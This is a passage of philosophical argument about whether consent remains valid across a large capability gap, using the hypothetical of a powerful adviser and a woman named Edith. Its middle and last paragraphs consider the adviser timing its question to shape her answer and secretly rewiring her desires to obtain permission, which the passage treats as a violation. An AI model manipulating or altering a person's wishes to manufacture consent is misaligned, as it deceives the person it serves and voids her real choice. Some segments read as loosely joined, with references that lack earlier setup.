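A large gap in capability plausibly weakens consent to the extent that the stronger party determined the answer, and this plausibly matters most when the change is permanent. But some consent across a large gap still counts. Otherwise Edith couldn't validly let the adviser cure an infection, even though she wants to be well and would say so however it asked. The adviser would have to leave her ill or treat her without valid permission.

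On that view, Edith's yes doesn't authorise the treatment, because it depended on which evening the adviser chose. If she had wanted for ten years to be placid and would say yes on nearly any day, the adviser would have discovered her wish instead of creating it, and her consent could count despite the gap between them. Someone who cares only about sovereignty might accept her yes in both cases, while someone who thinks no competent adult can authorise the loss of her own grief would reject it in both.

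The rewired Edith wants the treatment more than anything, and being refused it would make her miserable. If her consent is enough, the adviser gains permission by secretly altering her. If it isn't, other people have to deny her what she wants most, and changing her back against her will would be a second violation. It might be best to tell her what happened, keep the adviser away and give her a long time to decide whether she wants to keep the wish it gave her.
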